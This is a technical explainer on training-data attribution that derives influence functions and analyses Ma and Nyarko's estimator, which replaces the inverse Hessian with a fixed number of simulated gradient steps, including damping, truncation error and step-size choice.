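# Estimating training-data influence by simulating a fixed number of gradient steps

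## What is the influence of a training example, and why does computing it call for an inverse Hessian?

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Given one of the model's outputs, an attribution method assigns each training example a score for how much it contributed to that output. People use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, and have started to discuss using them to work out what a model's owner owes a publisher whose text was in the training set.

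Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, are among the most studied measures of a training example's effect. An influence function predicts how an output would change if one example had carried a different weight in training, without any retraining. It is hard to compute because its formula contains the inverse of a very large matrix, the Hessian. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) avoids the inverse by briefly training the model further on a slightly altered loss. The method still aims to estimate the classical influence, so this section explains that quantity first.

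### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(θ; b) measures how badly the model does on example b, and the training loss L(θ) is its mean over all N training examples. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of L with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving θ a small step against the gradient. At a minimum, which we call θ*, the gradient is zero.

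Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to four measurements, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a measurement x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient of the mean loss is then θ − 3, which is zero at the average, θ* = 3. The second derivative, or curvature, is 1 everywhere. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as θ moves, so the higher it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum.

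With many parameters, the curvature of the loss L depends on direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, describes the curvature in every direction. A small step v away from θ* changes the gradient by Hv. If v is an eigenvector of H, this change is parallel to the step, so Hv = σv for some number σ. This number is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss in that direction.

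### The counterfactual question

Let b be a training example and q a query, the input whose output we care about. Let F(q; θ) be a quantity we measure on q, such as the loss or the log-probability of an answer. We want to know what F would have been if b had not been in the training set.

"In or out" is a yes-or-no matter, and calculus needs something continuous, so the standard move is to put a dial on b's weight:

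L_ε(θ) = L(θ) + (ε/N) ℓ(θ; b)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary training loss. A small positive ε up-weights b and a small negative one down-weights it. At ε = −1 the extra term cancels b's own term in the mean, and b has gone. (The formula still divides by N rather than N − 1, but that rescales the loss without moving its minimum.)

The direct way to answer the question is to delete b and train again. Doing this for every example in a training set of size N takes N + 1 trained models (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). This is feasible for small problems. For *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 leave-one-out models, using a small network and a training set of 5,000 handwritten digits. It is impractical for a language model when even one training run strains the budget.

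### Deriving the influence function

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics. Cook and Weisberg developed them for regression diagnostics in the early 1980s, on problems as small as 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning, and the derivation below is essentially the one in that paper, written in the ε/N scaling.

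Let θ(ε) be the minimum of L_ε, so that θ(0) = θ*. At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever ε is:

∇L(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇ℓ(θ(ε); b) = 0

Because this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must be zero as well. Differentiate, then set ε = 0. The first term gives H times dθ/dε, by the chain rule. The second gives g_b/N, where g_b is the gradient of b's loss at θ*, plus a piece that still carries a factor of ε and so vanishes. What remains is

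H · dθ/dε + g_b/N = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ g_b

Up-weighting b pushes the parameters downhill on b's loss, in the direction −g_b. They move away from θ* until the slope of the rest of the loss cancels this push. In a direction with curvature σ, moving a distance s creates an opposing slope of σs, so the parameters move a distance proportional to 1/σ. This scaling is applied by the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

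One more use of the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. With g_q for the gradient of F on the query,

dF/dε = −(1/N) g_q⊤ H⁻¹ g_b

Implicit differentiation finds how an optimum moves by using the fact that the gradient there stays at zero. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but the argument doesn't require convexity, though many readers have thought it does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) redoes the argument with the implicit function theorem and shows that it works at any strict local minimum of a smooth loss where H is invertible. The formula then describes how that particular minimum shifts. The theorem doesn't establish whether retraining from scratch would lead to the same minimum.

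### Signs and scales

The literature is untidy here, and it is easy to lose a minus sign or a factor of N when moving between papers.

| Source | Altered loss | Removal of b | Quantity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | L + εℓ | ε = −1/N | −g_q⊤ H⁻¹ g_b, effect of adding weight |
| Bae and colleagues | L + (ε/N)ℓ | ε = −1 | g_q⊤ H⁻¹ g_b, effect of removal, with 1/N dropped |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | L − εℓ | ε = 1/N | H⁻¹ g_b, movement of the parameters |
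| Ma and Nyarko | L ± (ε/N)ℓ | ε = −1 | −g_q⊤ H⁻¹ g_b, effect of adding weight |

The second row refers to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024). In the last row, Ma and Nyarko's target and estimator are slightly inconsistent. They state the target with a 1/N in front, but their estimator divides by ε/N instead of ε, so it estimates the version without the 1/N. N is the same for every example, so no ranking changes. From here on, the score is −g_q⊤ H⁻¹ g_b, the first-order effect on q per unit of added weight ε/N. Multiplying the score by −1/N gives the predicted change in q when the example is removed.

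When F is a loss, a negative score means that extra weight on b lowers the loss on q, so b is helpful. Some authors call this "positive influence", which is confusing because the score is negative.

### A worked case

We can calculate the influence of the 6 in the earlier example of four measurements. The trained parameter is 3. We take the output on q to be the model's guess, F = θ, so g_q = 1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is g_b = 3 − 6 = −3, and H = 1. The score is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3, so removing the 6 should move the output by −3/4, from 3 to 2.25.

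Retraining here only means averaging 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2, a change of −1. The formula's prediction of −0.75 has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

Although the loss is exactly quadratic, the influence estimate has some error because the formula holds H fixed at its full-data value. Deleting the 6 removes its share of the curvature as well as its pull on θ. The exact minimum is θ(ε) = 3 + 3ε/(4 + ε), while the influence function keeps only the linear part, 3 + 3ε/4. At ε = 0.1, the exact change in θ is 0.073 and the estimate is 0.075. For full removal, the true change in this model is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, so it is a third larger at N = 4 and 0.02% larger at N = 5,000. The linear approximation is therefore more accurate for large training sets, at least when removing one example at a time.

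### Why nobody inverts the Hessian

The Hessian H of a model with p parameters has p² entries. The tiny test network in Ma and Nyarko's experiments has 0.11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 12 billion entries, or 48 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a GPT-2 language model with 120 million parameters, the Hessian would take up about 58 petabytes. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting H takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations, and for GPT-2 the p³ term alone is around 10²⁴.

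One can multiply H by a vector v without ever forming H. A small step v changes the gradient by about Hv, so subtracting the gradient at θ* from the gradient at θ* + rv, for some tiny r, and dividing by r gives approximately the Hessian-vector product Hv. This takes two gradient computations. Automatic differentiation gives Hv exactly, by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the result. Koh and Liang rely on this trick, which they credit to Pearlmutter (1994). For a single training example, it takes about as much compute as a gradient. For the full mean loss, it takes a pass through all N examples, though a random batch gives an unbiased estimate.

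A Hessian-vector product gives Hv for a chosen vector v, but the influence formula needs H⁻¹g_b, the vector x that solves Hx = g_b. A single product does not solve that equation, so existing methods either multiply by H many times to approach the solution, as conjugate gradient and LiSSA do, or replace H with a structured approximation that is easy to invert, as EK-FAC does.

Because H is symmetric, one can apply its inverse to either the query gradient g_q or the training gradient g_b. Koh and Liang solve for H⁻¹g_q once per query and take its dot product with every training gradient. Ma and Nyarko instead compute H⁻¹g_b once per training example and reuse the result for all later queries, arguing that a deployed model may answer billions of queries but has a fixed set of data sources.

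### Flat and negative curvature

Suppose a model's Hessian has two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues (curvatures) 4 and 0.1, and that g_b and g_q both have component 1 along each. The score is −(1/4 + 1/0.1) = −10.25, and 98% of it comes from the flatter direction. If the true curvature there were 0.05 rather than 0.1, that direction's contribution would double. Small errors in small eigenvalues therefore cause large errors in the score, and if an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the inverse does not exist.

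Negative eigenvalues are worse because they can flip the sign of the estimate. If the second curvature is −0.1, the sum becomes −(1/4 − 10) = +9.75, and a helpful example looks harmful. The derivation also assumes that θ* is a minimum, which is false if any curvature is negative, because the loss then decreases in both directions along that eigenvector. This is common in neural networks, since training usually stops before it reaches a true minimum, and the Hessian at the stopping point can have negative eigenvalues.

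The usual remedy is damping. Add a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue, so that H becomes H_λ = H + λI and each curvature σ becomes h = σ + λ. The target is now the damped influence score,

−g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b

Adding λ is equivalent to penalizing the squared distance from θ*, which keeps the parameters from moving far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The value of λ must be large enough to make every eigenvalue positive. With a curvature of −0.1, λ = 0.1 causes a division by zero, while λ = 0.3 gives h = 0.2 and a contribution of −5.

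Damping also changes the score when every curvature is positive. In the example with curvatures 4 and 0.1, setting λ = 0.1 changes the score from −10.25 to −5.24. The steep direction's contribution barely changes, while the flat direction's is halved. So people who choose different values of λ are estimating different quantities. Bae and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, though it can still have zero eigenvalues.

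### How to tell whether an estimate is any good

The obvious way to test influence estimates is to remove examples, retrain the model, and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. The leave-one-out (LOO) score is the correlation between the two. Deng and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and actual changes fit a straight line. In an early version of this test, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters and λ = 0.01, the correlation was 0.86.

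The second figure needs some care because Koh and Liang tested only the 100 examples with the largest influence, where the signal is strongest. They also "retrained" by continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the example. Bae and colleagues object that this may partly measure the effect of training for longer, especially when the network had not converged, as was the case here.

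Retraining a network from scratch on identical data gives different outputs, because its final parameters depend on its random starting point and the order of its batches. The effect of one example shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, but the noise between runs need not shrink as N grows. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) studied this sensitivity, and Bae and colleagues cite it for the observation that retraining noise often obscures the effect of removing one example. In the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, no method did well on LOO for the small neural network, although all of them beat chance on logistic regression.

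Averaging over many training runs makes the effect of a single example measurable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network on a dataset about concrete and found a LOO correlation close to zero on noisy individual measurements, but it rose towards 90% as they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The effect is therefore real and predictable but very small, and detecting it takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a LOO test on GPT2-small that took 2,550 training runs to cover 50 removed examples, even with paired runs that shared their starting point and batch order to reduce noise. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes asking how one particular trained model would respond to a change in its data, rather than what the learning algorithm would do on average.

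Most researchers now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead. They draw random subsets of the training data, often half the data each, and train a model on each one. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between those sums and the retrained models' outputs on q, averaged over queries, so it compares only the ranking of the subsets. It also takes a lot of computation. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets and train between 5 and 100 models on each.

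LDS is less noisy because it changes far more data at once. If the effects of individual examples add up, their sum over a random half of the data varies between subsets about √N/2 times as much as the effects vary between single examples. For N = 5,000, this makes the signal 35 times larger while the background noise stays the same. Bae and colleagues find that the LDS drops sharply when they shrink the removed part to a single example. However, a high LDS supports a claim about groups, and predictions for any one example in the group can still be poor.

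Both measures also ignore scale, so multiplying every score by ten changes neither correlation. This doesn't matter for ranking training examples by importance, but a good LOO score or LDS is no evidence that the method estimates the size of the effect correctly.

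## How can a fixed number of simulated gradient steps replace the inverse Hessian?

The influence formula predicts where the minimum of the training loss would move if example b carried a little more weight. Gradient descent can find that new minimum without the formula, by starting at the trained parameters θ*, changing the weight on b, and taking steps until the parameters settle. The resulting change in the parameters equals the inverse-Hessian term to first order, and no step inverts a matrix. Ma and Nyarko use this idea in their estimator but stop after a fixed number of steps, T. They run the simulation twice, once with b's weight raised and once with it lowered, and compare the model's output on the query q under the two sets of parameters.

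Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions correspond more naturally to "warm-start" retraining, which starts from θ*, than to retraining from a random starting point. Influence functions and warm-start retraining both describe what happens near θ*. The simulation is a short warm-start run, so it does too.

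### Two runs from the same starting point

The two altered losses are L(θ) + (ε/N) ℓ(θ; b) and L(θ) − (ε/N) ℓ(θ; b). Many derivations of the influence function need only one of them. For example, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses only the down-weighted loss. Simulating gradient steps on both doubles the computation but makes the final error much smaller.

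To estimate the damped influence score, both losses also need a penalty on the distance from θ*:

L_±(θ) = L(θ) ± (ε/N) ℓ(θ; b) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

Each run starts at θ* and takes T gradient-descent steps with step size η. Write d_t for the displacement after t steps, meaning the current parameters minus θ*. To find the next displacement we need the gradient of L_± at θ* + d_t, and it has three parts:

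- The training loss contributes ∇L(θ*) + H d_t, to first order. The first term is zero because θ* is a minimum.
- The extra weight on b contributes ±(ε/N) g_b. It also contributes ±(ε/N) H_b d_t, where H_b is the Hessian of b's own loss, but this is a product of two small quantities and we can drop it for now.
- The penalty contributes exactly λ d_t.

The sum is H_λ d_t ± (ε/N) g_b. A gradient step subtracts η times this, which gives the recursion

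d_{t+1} = (I − ηH_λ) d_t ∓ η(ε/N) g_b

The upper sign applies to the up-weighted run. The omitted terms are of order (ε/N)², so halving ε reduces them by a factor of about four.

Each step of the up-weighted run therefore multiplies the displacement built up so far by I − ηH_λ and adds the same small push, −η(ε/N) g_b. For a small enough η, the multiplication shrinks the displacement, because the rest of the loss and the penalty pull the parameters back towards θ*.

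### Adding up the steps

Both runs start with d_0 = 0. After one step the displacement is ∓η(ε/N) g_b. After two steps it is ∓η(ε/N) [I + (I − ηH_λ)] g_b, which is the first push after one round of shrinking plus a fresh push. Continuing to T steps gives

d_T = ∓(ε/N) S_T g_b, where S_T = η Σ (I − ηH_λ)^t for t from 0 to T − 1

The response operator S_T is a geometric series, with a matrix in place of the usual ratio. To sum it, multiply by H_λ. Since ηH_λ equals I minus the ratio I − ηH_λ, neighbouring terms cancel and only the first and last survive: H_λ S_T = I − (I − ηH_λ)^T. Therefore

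S_T = H_λ⁻¹ (I − (I − ηH_λ)^T)

The inverse in this expression is just shorthand for the sum, and the simulation never computes an inverse. Along an eigenvector with damped curvature h, the response is (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h. If ηh lies between 0 and 2, (1 − ηh)^T goes to zero as T grows. When this holds for every eigenvalue, S_T approaches H_λ⁻¹ and the displacement approaches ∓(ε/N) H_λ⁻¹ g_b, which is the first-order shift in the minimum of the penalised loss.

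In a one-parameter model with h = 0.5, g_b = 1 and η = 0.1, the first step gives a response of 0.1. The second step keeps 95% of that and adds another 0.1, giving 0.195.

| Steps T | Response S_T g_b | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.452 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.283 | 64% |
| 50 | 1.846 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.988 | 99% |
| No limit on T | 2 | 100% |

If ε/N is 0.001, after 20 steps the up-weighted run has moved the parameter by −0.00128, while the new minimum is 0.002 from the starting point. The shortfall depends on the curvature because flatter directions take longer to converge.

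*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution methods by the matrix that turns b's gradient into a parameter change. This matrix is ηI for a single step and the inverse Hessian for full re-optimisation. S_T equals ηI at T = 1 and, with damping, approaches H_λ⁻¹ as T grows. At T = 1 the score is −η g_q⊤g_b, a scaled dot product of two gradients with no curvature term.

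A few steps may not get far from that starting point. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and ranked training examples by their influence, using η = 0.1 and a damping of 0.01. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.957 between the one-step and five-step rankings, but only 0.043 between the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 0.970 and 0.058.

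After five steps at η = 0.1, the formula for S_T gives a response of 0.452 in a direction with h = 0.5 and 0.499 in a much flatter direction with h = 0.01. Because these responses are nearly equal, S_5 is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and a five-step simulation with these settings is nearly a gradient dot product. Calling it an inverse-Hessian estimate is misleading, even though a longer run would become one, with the two responses approaching 2 and 100.

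### Where the damping enters

Ma and Nyarko's algorithm, as written, does not simulate the damping in their formula. Its update is plain gradient descent on two losses that contain no penalty, so its response operator contains H rather than H_λ. They introduce damping only afterward, by replacing H with H_λ in the formula for S_T. Anyone who codes the update as printed therefore gets the undamped operator, regardless of λ.

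The 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues shows that adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to both losses is equivalent to damping. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) finds the same correspondence in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem sits inside another, as when someone tunes the settings of a training run. Implementing the penalty requires keeping a copy of θ* and subtracting an extra ηλ(θ_t − θ*) at every step.

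The penalty makes a large difference when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. In a direction with curvature −0.1, using step size η = 0.1 and no penalty, each step multiplies the earlier displacement by 1.01, and after 200 steps the response is 63 and still growing. A penalty of λ = 0.3 raises the curvature to 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.98 and the response after 200 steps is 4.91, close to its limit of 5.

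The penalty has to be centred on θ*. Adding ordinary weight decay, which penalises the distance from zero, would be a mistake, since its gradient at θ* is λθ* and both runs would start to drift even with ε = 0. (Weight decay used in the original training is harmless. It belongs to L, and the gradient of L at θ* is zero with that term included.)

### Reading the score from two forward passes

The two runs end at parameters θ* + d⁺ and θ* + d⁻. The score we want is −g_q⊤ S_T g_b, and the obvious way to get it is to compute the query gradient g_q and take a dot product. Ma and Nyarko avoid computing g_q by evaluating the output F at both endpoints:

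s(b, q) = [F(q; θ* + d⁺) − F(q; θ* + d⁻)] / (2ε/N)

To see why this works, expand F around θ*. For a small displacement d,

F(q; θ* + d) = F(q; θ*) + g_q⊤d + ½ d⊤H_q d + higher-order terms

where H_q is the Hessian of F on the query. Now subtract the expansion for d⁻ from the one for d⁺.

The constant F(q; θ*) cancels exactly. The linear terms reinforce each other, since the two runs move in opposite directions, and they give −2(ε/N) g_q⊤ S_T g_b. The quadratic terms almost cancel, because reversing a displacement doesn't change its square. What remains of them is ½(d⁺ − d⁻)⊤H_q(d⁺ + d⁻). The difference d⁺ − d⁻ is of order ε/N, and the sum d⁺ + d⁻ is of order (ε/N)², so the product is of order (ε/N)³. Dividing everything by 2ε/N leaves

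s(b, q) = −g_q⊤ S_T g_b + an error of order (ε/N)²

Ma and Nyarko prove by induction over the steps that d⁺ + d⁻ is this small. A quicker argument uses the fact that the down-weighted run is the up-weighted run with −ε in place of ε. The output at the end of either run is then a single function φ of the added weight x = ε/N, and the numerator of the score is φ(x) − φ(−x). The even powers in the power series of φ are the same at x and −x, so they cancel in the difference. The next remaining term after the linear one is in x³, which becomes x² after the division. The leading effect of the earlier term with H_b is proportional to x², so it cancels too.

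This error is separate from the truncation error. Shrinking ε brings the score closer to −g_q⊤ S_T g_b, but bringing S_T closer to H_λ⁻¹ requires a larger T.

Dividing by 2ε/N rather than 2ε drops the 1/N of Ma and Nyarko's stated target, which leaves rankings unchanged, as noted earlier.

### A variant with one trajectory

The two runs are nearly mirror images, so Ma and Nyarko also propose simulating only the up-weighted one and using −d⁺ in place of d⁻:

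s(b, q) = [F(q; θ* + d⁺) − F(q; θ* − d⁺)] / (2ε/N)

This halves the computation needed for the simulation, but the error is of order ε/N instead of (ε/N)². Each query still needs two forward passes per training example.

The extra error comes from d⁺ itself. The curvature of F doesn't cause it, because the two displacements are now exact opposites and the quadratic terms in F cancel. To second order, d⁺ = −(ε/N) S_T g_b + (ε/N)² c for some vector c. A real down-weighted run would reverse only the first term, but the mirror image reverses both, so (ε/N) g_q⊤c remains after the division.

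The model fitted to the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows the difference. Its trained parameter is 3, and the influence score of the 6 is also 3. Suppose both runs continue to convergence with no damping, so there is no truncation error. With x = ε/N, the up-weighted run moves the parameter by 3x/(1 + x) and the down-weighted run moves it by −3x/(1 − x). The two-run score is then 3/(1 − x²), and the mirrored score is 3/(1 + x).

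| ε | ε/N | Two runs | One mirrored run | Exact first-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.0303 | 2.7273 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.0003 | 2.9703 | 3 |

Making ε ten times smaller divides the two-run error by about 100 and the mirrored error by about 9. In this model, c comes entirely from b's curvature, which the influence formula leaves out.

Ma and Nyarko describe the added bias as small in practice, but they publish no comparison of the two variants. They also don't discuss another weakness of the mirrored version. Suppose training stopped slightly short of the minimum, so that the gradient of L at θ* is a small vector r instead of zero. Both runs then drift by −S_T r. The two-run score cancels this drift to first order. The mirrored score reverses the drift along with everything else, which adds an extra −g_q⊤ S_T r/(ε/N) that grows as ε shrinks. In the one-parameter example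 with g_b = 1, a leftover gradient of 0.001 doubles the score when ε/N is 0.001.

The extra amount is the same for every b, so to first order it doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a given query, but it can badly distort the size of a score or flip its sign. A third run with ε = 0 would measure the drift. That run doesn't involve b, so one would be enough for the whole training set.

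### The procedure in order

With the penalty included, the two-run method goes as follows.

1. Train the model and save θ*. Choose T, η, λ and a small ε, with ηh between 0 and 2 for every damped curvature h.
2. Pick a training example b and set two copies of the parameters to θ*.
3. Take T steps with each copy. At each step, subtract η times the sum of ∇L(θ), λ(θ − θ*) and either +(ε/N)∇ℓ(θ; b) for the first copy or −(ε/N)∇ℓ(θ; b) for the second.
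4. Store the two displacements d⁺ and d⁻, and repeat from step 2 for every other example of interest.
5. When a query q arrives, run the model forward on it with parameters θ* + d⁺ and again with θ* + d⁻.
6. Subtract the second output from the first and divide by 2ε/N. The result is the score for b on q.

For the mirrored variant, skip the second copy and use −d⁺ wherever d⁻ appears.

### The same response from Hessian-vector products

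Computing S_T g_b does not require changing the model's parameters. The procedure starts with a vector v and a running total p, both equal to g_b. Each of T − 1 rounds replaces v with v − ηH_λ v, which takes one Hessian-vector product, and then adds the new v to p. After the last round, ηp equals S_T g_b.

In the one-parameter example, v takes the values 1, 0.95 and 0.9025. Their sum is 2.8525, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.285, the same as the response after three simulated steps. If the sum continued forever, it would be the Neumann series for H_λ⁻¹. The simulation and the direct iteration both compute the first T terms of this series.

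The simulation and the direct iteration differ in how they compute the product with H. Subtracting one simulated run's update from the other's introduces the difference ∇L(θ* + d⁺) − ∇L(θ* + d⁻), which is approximately H(d⁺ − d⁻). Each pair of simulated steps therefore approximates one Hessian-vector product by finite differences, as in the previous section, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks. The direct iteration uses exact products, so it doesn't involve the added weight ε or the error that comes from its size.

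The query stage, which takes little compute, also works without the simulation. If S_T g_b has been computed by direct iteration, one can evaluate F at θ* − (ε/N) S_T g_b and θ* + (ε/N) S_T g_b and apply the same difference formula. The stored vector has no second-order part, so mirroring a single vector here gives an error of order (ε/N)². The simulation's advantage is mainly practical, because it runs on ordinary training code and needs no routine for second derivatives.

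This equivalence was known before it was used in data attribution. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, prove it for hyperparameters, settings such as the strength of weight decay that shape the training loss. Under their "Neumann-SGD" theorem, if gradient descent starts at the optimal weights, the derivative of the weights with respect to a hyperparameter after a given number of steps equals minus a truncated Neumann series times the rate at which the training gradient changes with that hyperparameter. They note that Shaban and colleagues also show this result.

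We can apply the theorem to attribution by treating ε as the hyperparameter. The gradient of L + (ε/N)ℓ(b) changes with ε at the rate g_b/N, so the weights change at the rate −(1/N) S_T g_b. This is the earlier displacement from up-weighting b, per unit of ε.

Lorraine and colleagues also tested both methods in practice by tuning a network that generates altered training images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier reached 94.6% test accuracy with three Neumann terms and 94.7% with three steps of unrolled differentiation, compared with 94.1% when the identity matrix replaced the inverse Hessian and 92.6% without tuning. The similarity of the first two results fits the theorem, although accuracy after a long tuning process is a coarse test of whether two derivatives agree.

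Vicol and colleagues point out that, for a general loss, differentiating through gradient steps matches the Neumann series only if the steps start where the gradient is zero. From such a point, the parameters don't move in a run with no added weight, so every step involves the same Hessian. From any other point, the parameters move and the Hessian changes along the way, so the power (I − ηH)^t becomes a product of different matrices. The starting point doesn't matter for a quadratic loss because its Hessian is the same everywhere.

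Lorraine and colleagues' paper has some misprints that matter when implementing the series. The theorem's convergence condition has I + H instead of I − H. The algorithm subtracts each new term from the running total instead of adding it, which would turn the total in the one-parameter example from 2.85 into −0.85. *On Training Implicit Meta-Learning With Applications to Inductive Weighing in Consistency Regularization* (2023) corrects this sign. The formula with a step size lacks a factor of η in front of the sum, so it converges to H⁻¹/η. Vicol and colleagues include the factor.

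### What "forward-only" refers to

Ma and Nyarko call their method "forward-only", which is true of the query stage. Once the displacements are stored, scoring a query takes two forward passes for each training example and no gradients.

The simulation computes gradients by backpropagation at every step of both runs. Ma and Nyarko measure its compute in backpropagations, the number of which is proportional to T times the number of examples. When they write that it uses "only forward steps", they must mean that it applies updates in sequence, as training does, without solving a linear system or differentiating back through the run. They also say the simulation happens "during training", but it can't begin until training has produced θ*.

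S_T is symmetric, like the inverse Hessian, so one could instead simulate extra weight on the query and then measure the loss of each training example. In the linear theory, this gives the same score.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes two altered models, one by gradient ascent on the query and one by gradient descent, and looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between them. It accounts for curvature by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a Fisher information matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, so it is not the fixed-step estimator in reverse. Working from the query suits someone investigating a few outputs against a large training set.

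## How large is the error from stopping after a fixed number of steps?

The simulation produces −g_q⊤ S_T g_b, while the damped influence score is −g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b. The truncation error is the first minus the second. Since S_T = H_λ⁻¹ (I − (I − ηH_λ)^T), the H_λ⁻¹ terms cancel and leave

truncation error = g_q⊤ (I − ηH_λ)^T H_λ⁻¹ g_b

Ma and Nyarko state the same formula and use it to explain how T, η and λ affect their results, but they consider only the overall size of (I − ηH_λ)^T. Splitting the error by eigenvector helps because the error can be negligible in one direction and nearly total in another. This section assumes that displacements are small enough for the linear theory to hold, so truncation is the only source of error.

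### One direction at a time

Let α_i be the component of g_b along the i-th eigenvector of H, γ_i the component of g_q, and h_i the damped curvature. Multiplying a vector by H_λ rescales each component by h_i and doesn't mix them, so both quantities become plain sums:

damped influence score = −Σ γ_i α_i / h_i

truncation error = Σ (γ_i α_i / h_i) (1 − ηh_i)^T

Each term of the error equals the matching term of the score with its sign reversed, multiplied by (1 − ηh_i)^T. After T steps, a direction with damped curvature h is therefore still missing a fraction (1 − ηh)^T of its full response.

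At T = 1, the missing fraction is 1 − ηh, so the response is ηh/h = η in every direction and the estimate reduces to the plain gradient inner product from the previous section.

To find the depth that brings the missing fraction down to τ, set (1 − ηh)^T = τ and take logarithms. For ηh between 0 and 1,

T = ln(1/τ) / (−ln(1 − ηh))

When ηh is small, the number of steps needed is close to ln(1/τ)/(ηh), or 4.6/(ηh) for a 1% error. Halving the curvature h doubles the number of steps. The number is less sensitive to the target error τ, since going from a 1% error to a 0.01% error also only doubles it.

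The table below uses η = 0.03, λ = 0.01 and T = 200, the number of steps at which Ma and Nyarko's scores level off on their small network.

| Curvature σ | Damped curvature h | Full response 1/h | Response after 200 steps | Missing fraction | Steps for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.01 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 13 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.2% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9.09 | 4.40 | 52% | 1,394 |
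| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 5.82 | 94% | 15,349 |

The inverse Hessian gives the direction with σ = 0 eleven times as much response as the direction with σ = 0.1. The simulation gives it 1.3 times as much. For directions with positive h and ηh below 1, no response can exceed ηT, which is 6 here, and every direction much flatter than 1/(ηT) = 0.17 ends up close to that ceiling. So a 200-step simulation acts like the inverse Hessian on steep directions and like a gradient inner product on flat ones. (The effect resembles extra damping of about 1/(ηT), a reading the next section takes up.)

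Ma and Nyarko attribute the plateau near 200 steps to the norm of (I − ηH_λ)^T becoming small. That norm equals the missing fraction in the worst direction, which is 94% in the table. With these settings and some directions of zero curvature, λ would have to be at least 0.76 for the norm to fall below 1%. They don't report the λ they used for the curve, and their printed update doesn't include one. The plateau is good evidence that the correlations with retraining had stopped improving, but weak evidence that S_T had come close to H_λ⁻¹.

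### The step size and the condition number

A larger η speeds up every flat direction, but only up to a point. If ηh = 1, a single step gives the exact response. Between 1 and 2 the factor 1 − ηh is negative, so the response overshoots its limit and swings around it while the swings die down. At ηh = 2 the response alternates forever between zero and twice the right value, and beyond that it grows without bound. (If h itself is negative, the response grows at any step size, which a later section covers.)

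All directions share one η, so the direction with the highest curvature, h_max, limits η to less than 2/h_max. For the curvatures in the table, this limit is about 0.2.

One can also ask which constant η makes the worst missing fraction as small as possible. The worst direction is always the flattest or the steepest. Raising η helps the flattest and eventually hurts the steepest, and the best compromise makes their factors equal in size, 1 − ηh_min = ηh_max − 1. This gives

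η = 2/(h_max + h_min)

and each step then multiplies the worst error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = h_max/h_min is the condition number. For large κ, reaching a relative error τ in every direction takes about (κ/2) ln(1/τ) steps, which is 2.3κ for a 1% error.

In the table κ is 1,001. The best step size is 0.1996, and it cuts the requirement from 15,349 steps to 2,305.

This choice is bad for a short simulation because it makes the steepest direction converge no faster than the flattest. The direction with σ = 10 converged in 13 steps at η = 0.03, but at η = 0.1996 its response is 33% of the right value after 200 steps and 167% after 201. Setting η = 1/h_max is safer. The steepest direction then converges in one step, and the flattest needs about 4,600 steps for a 1% error, twice the minimum.

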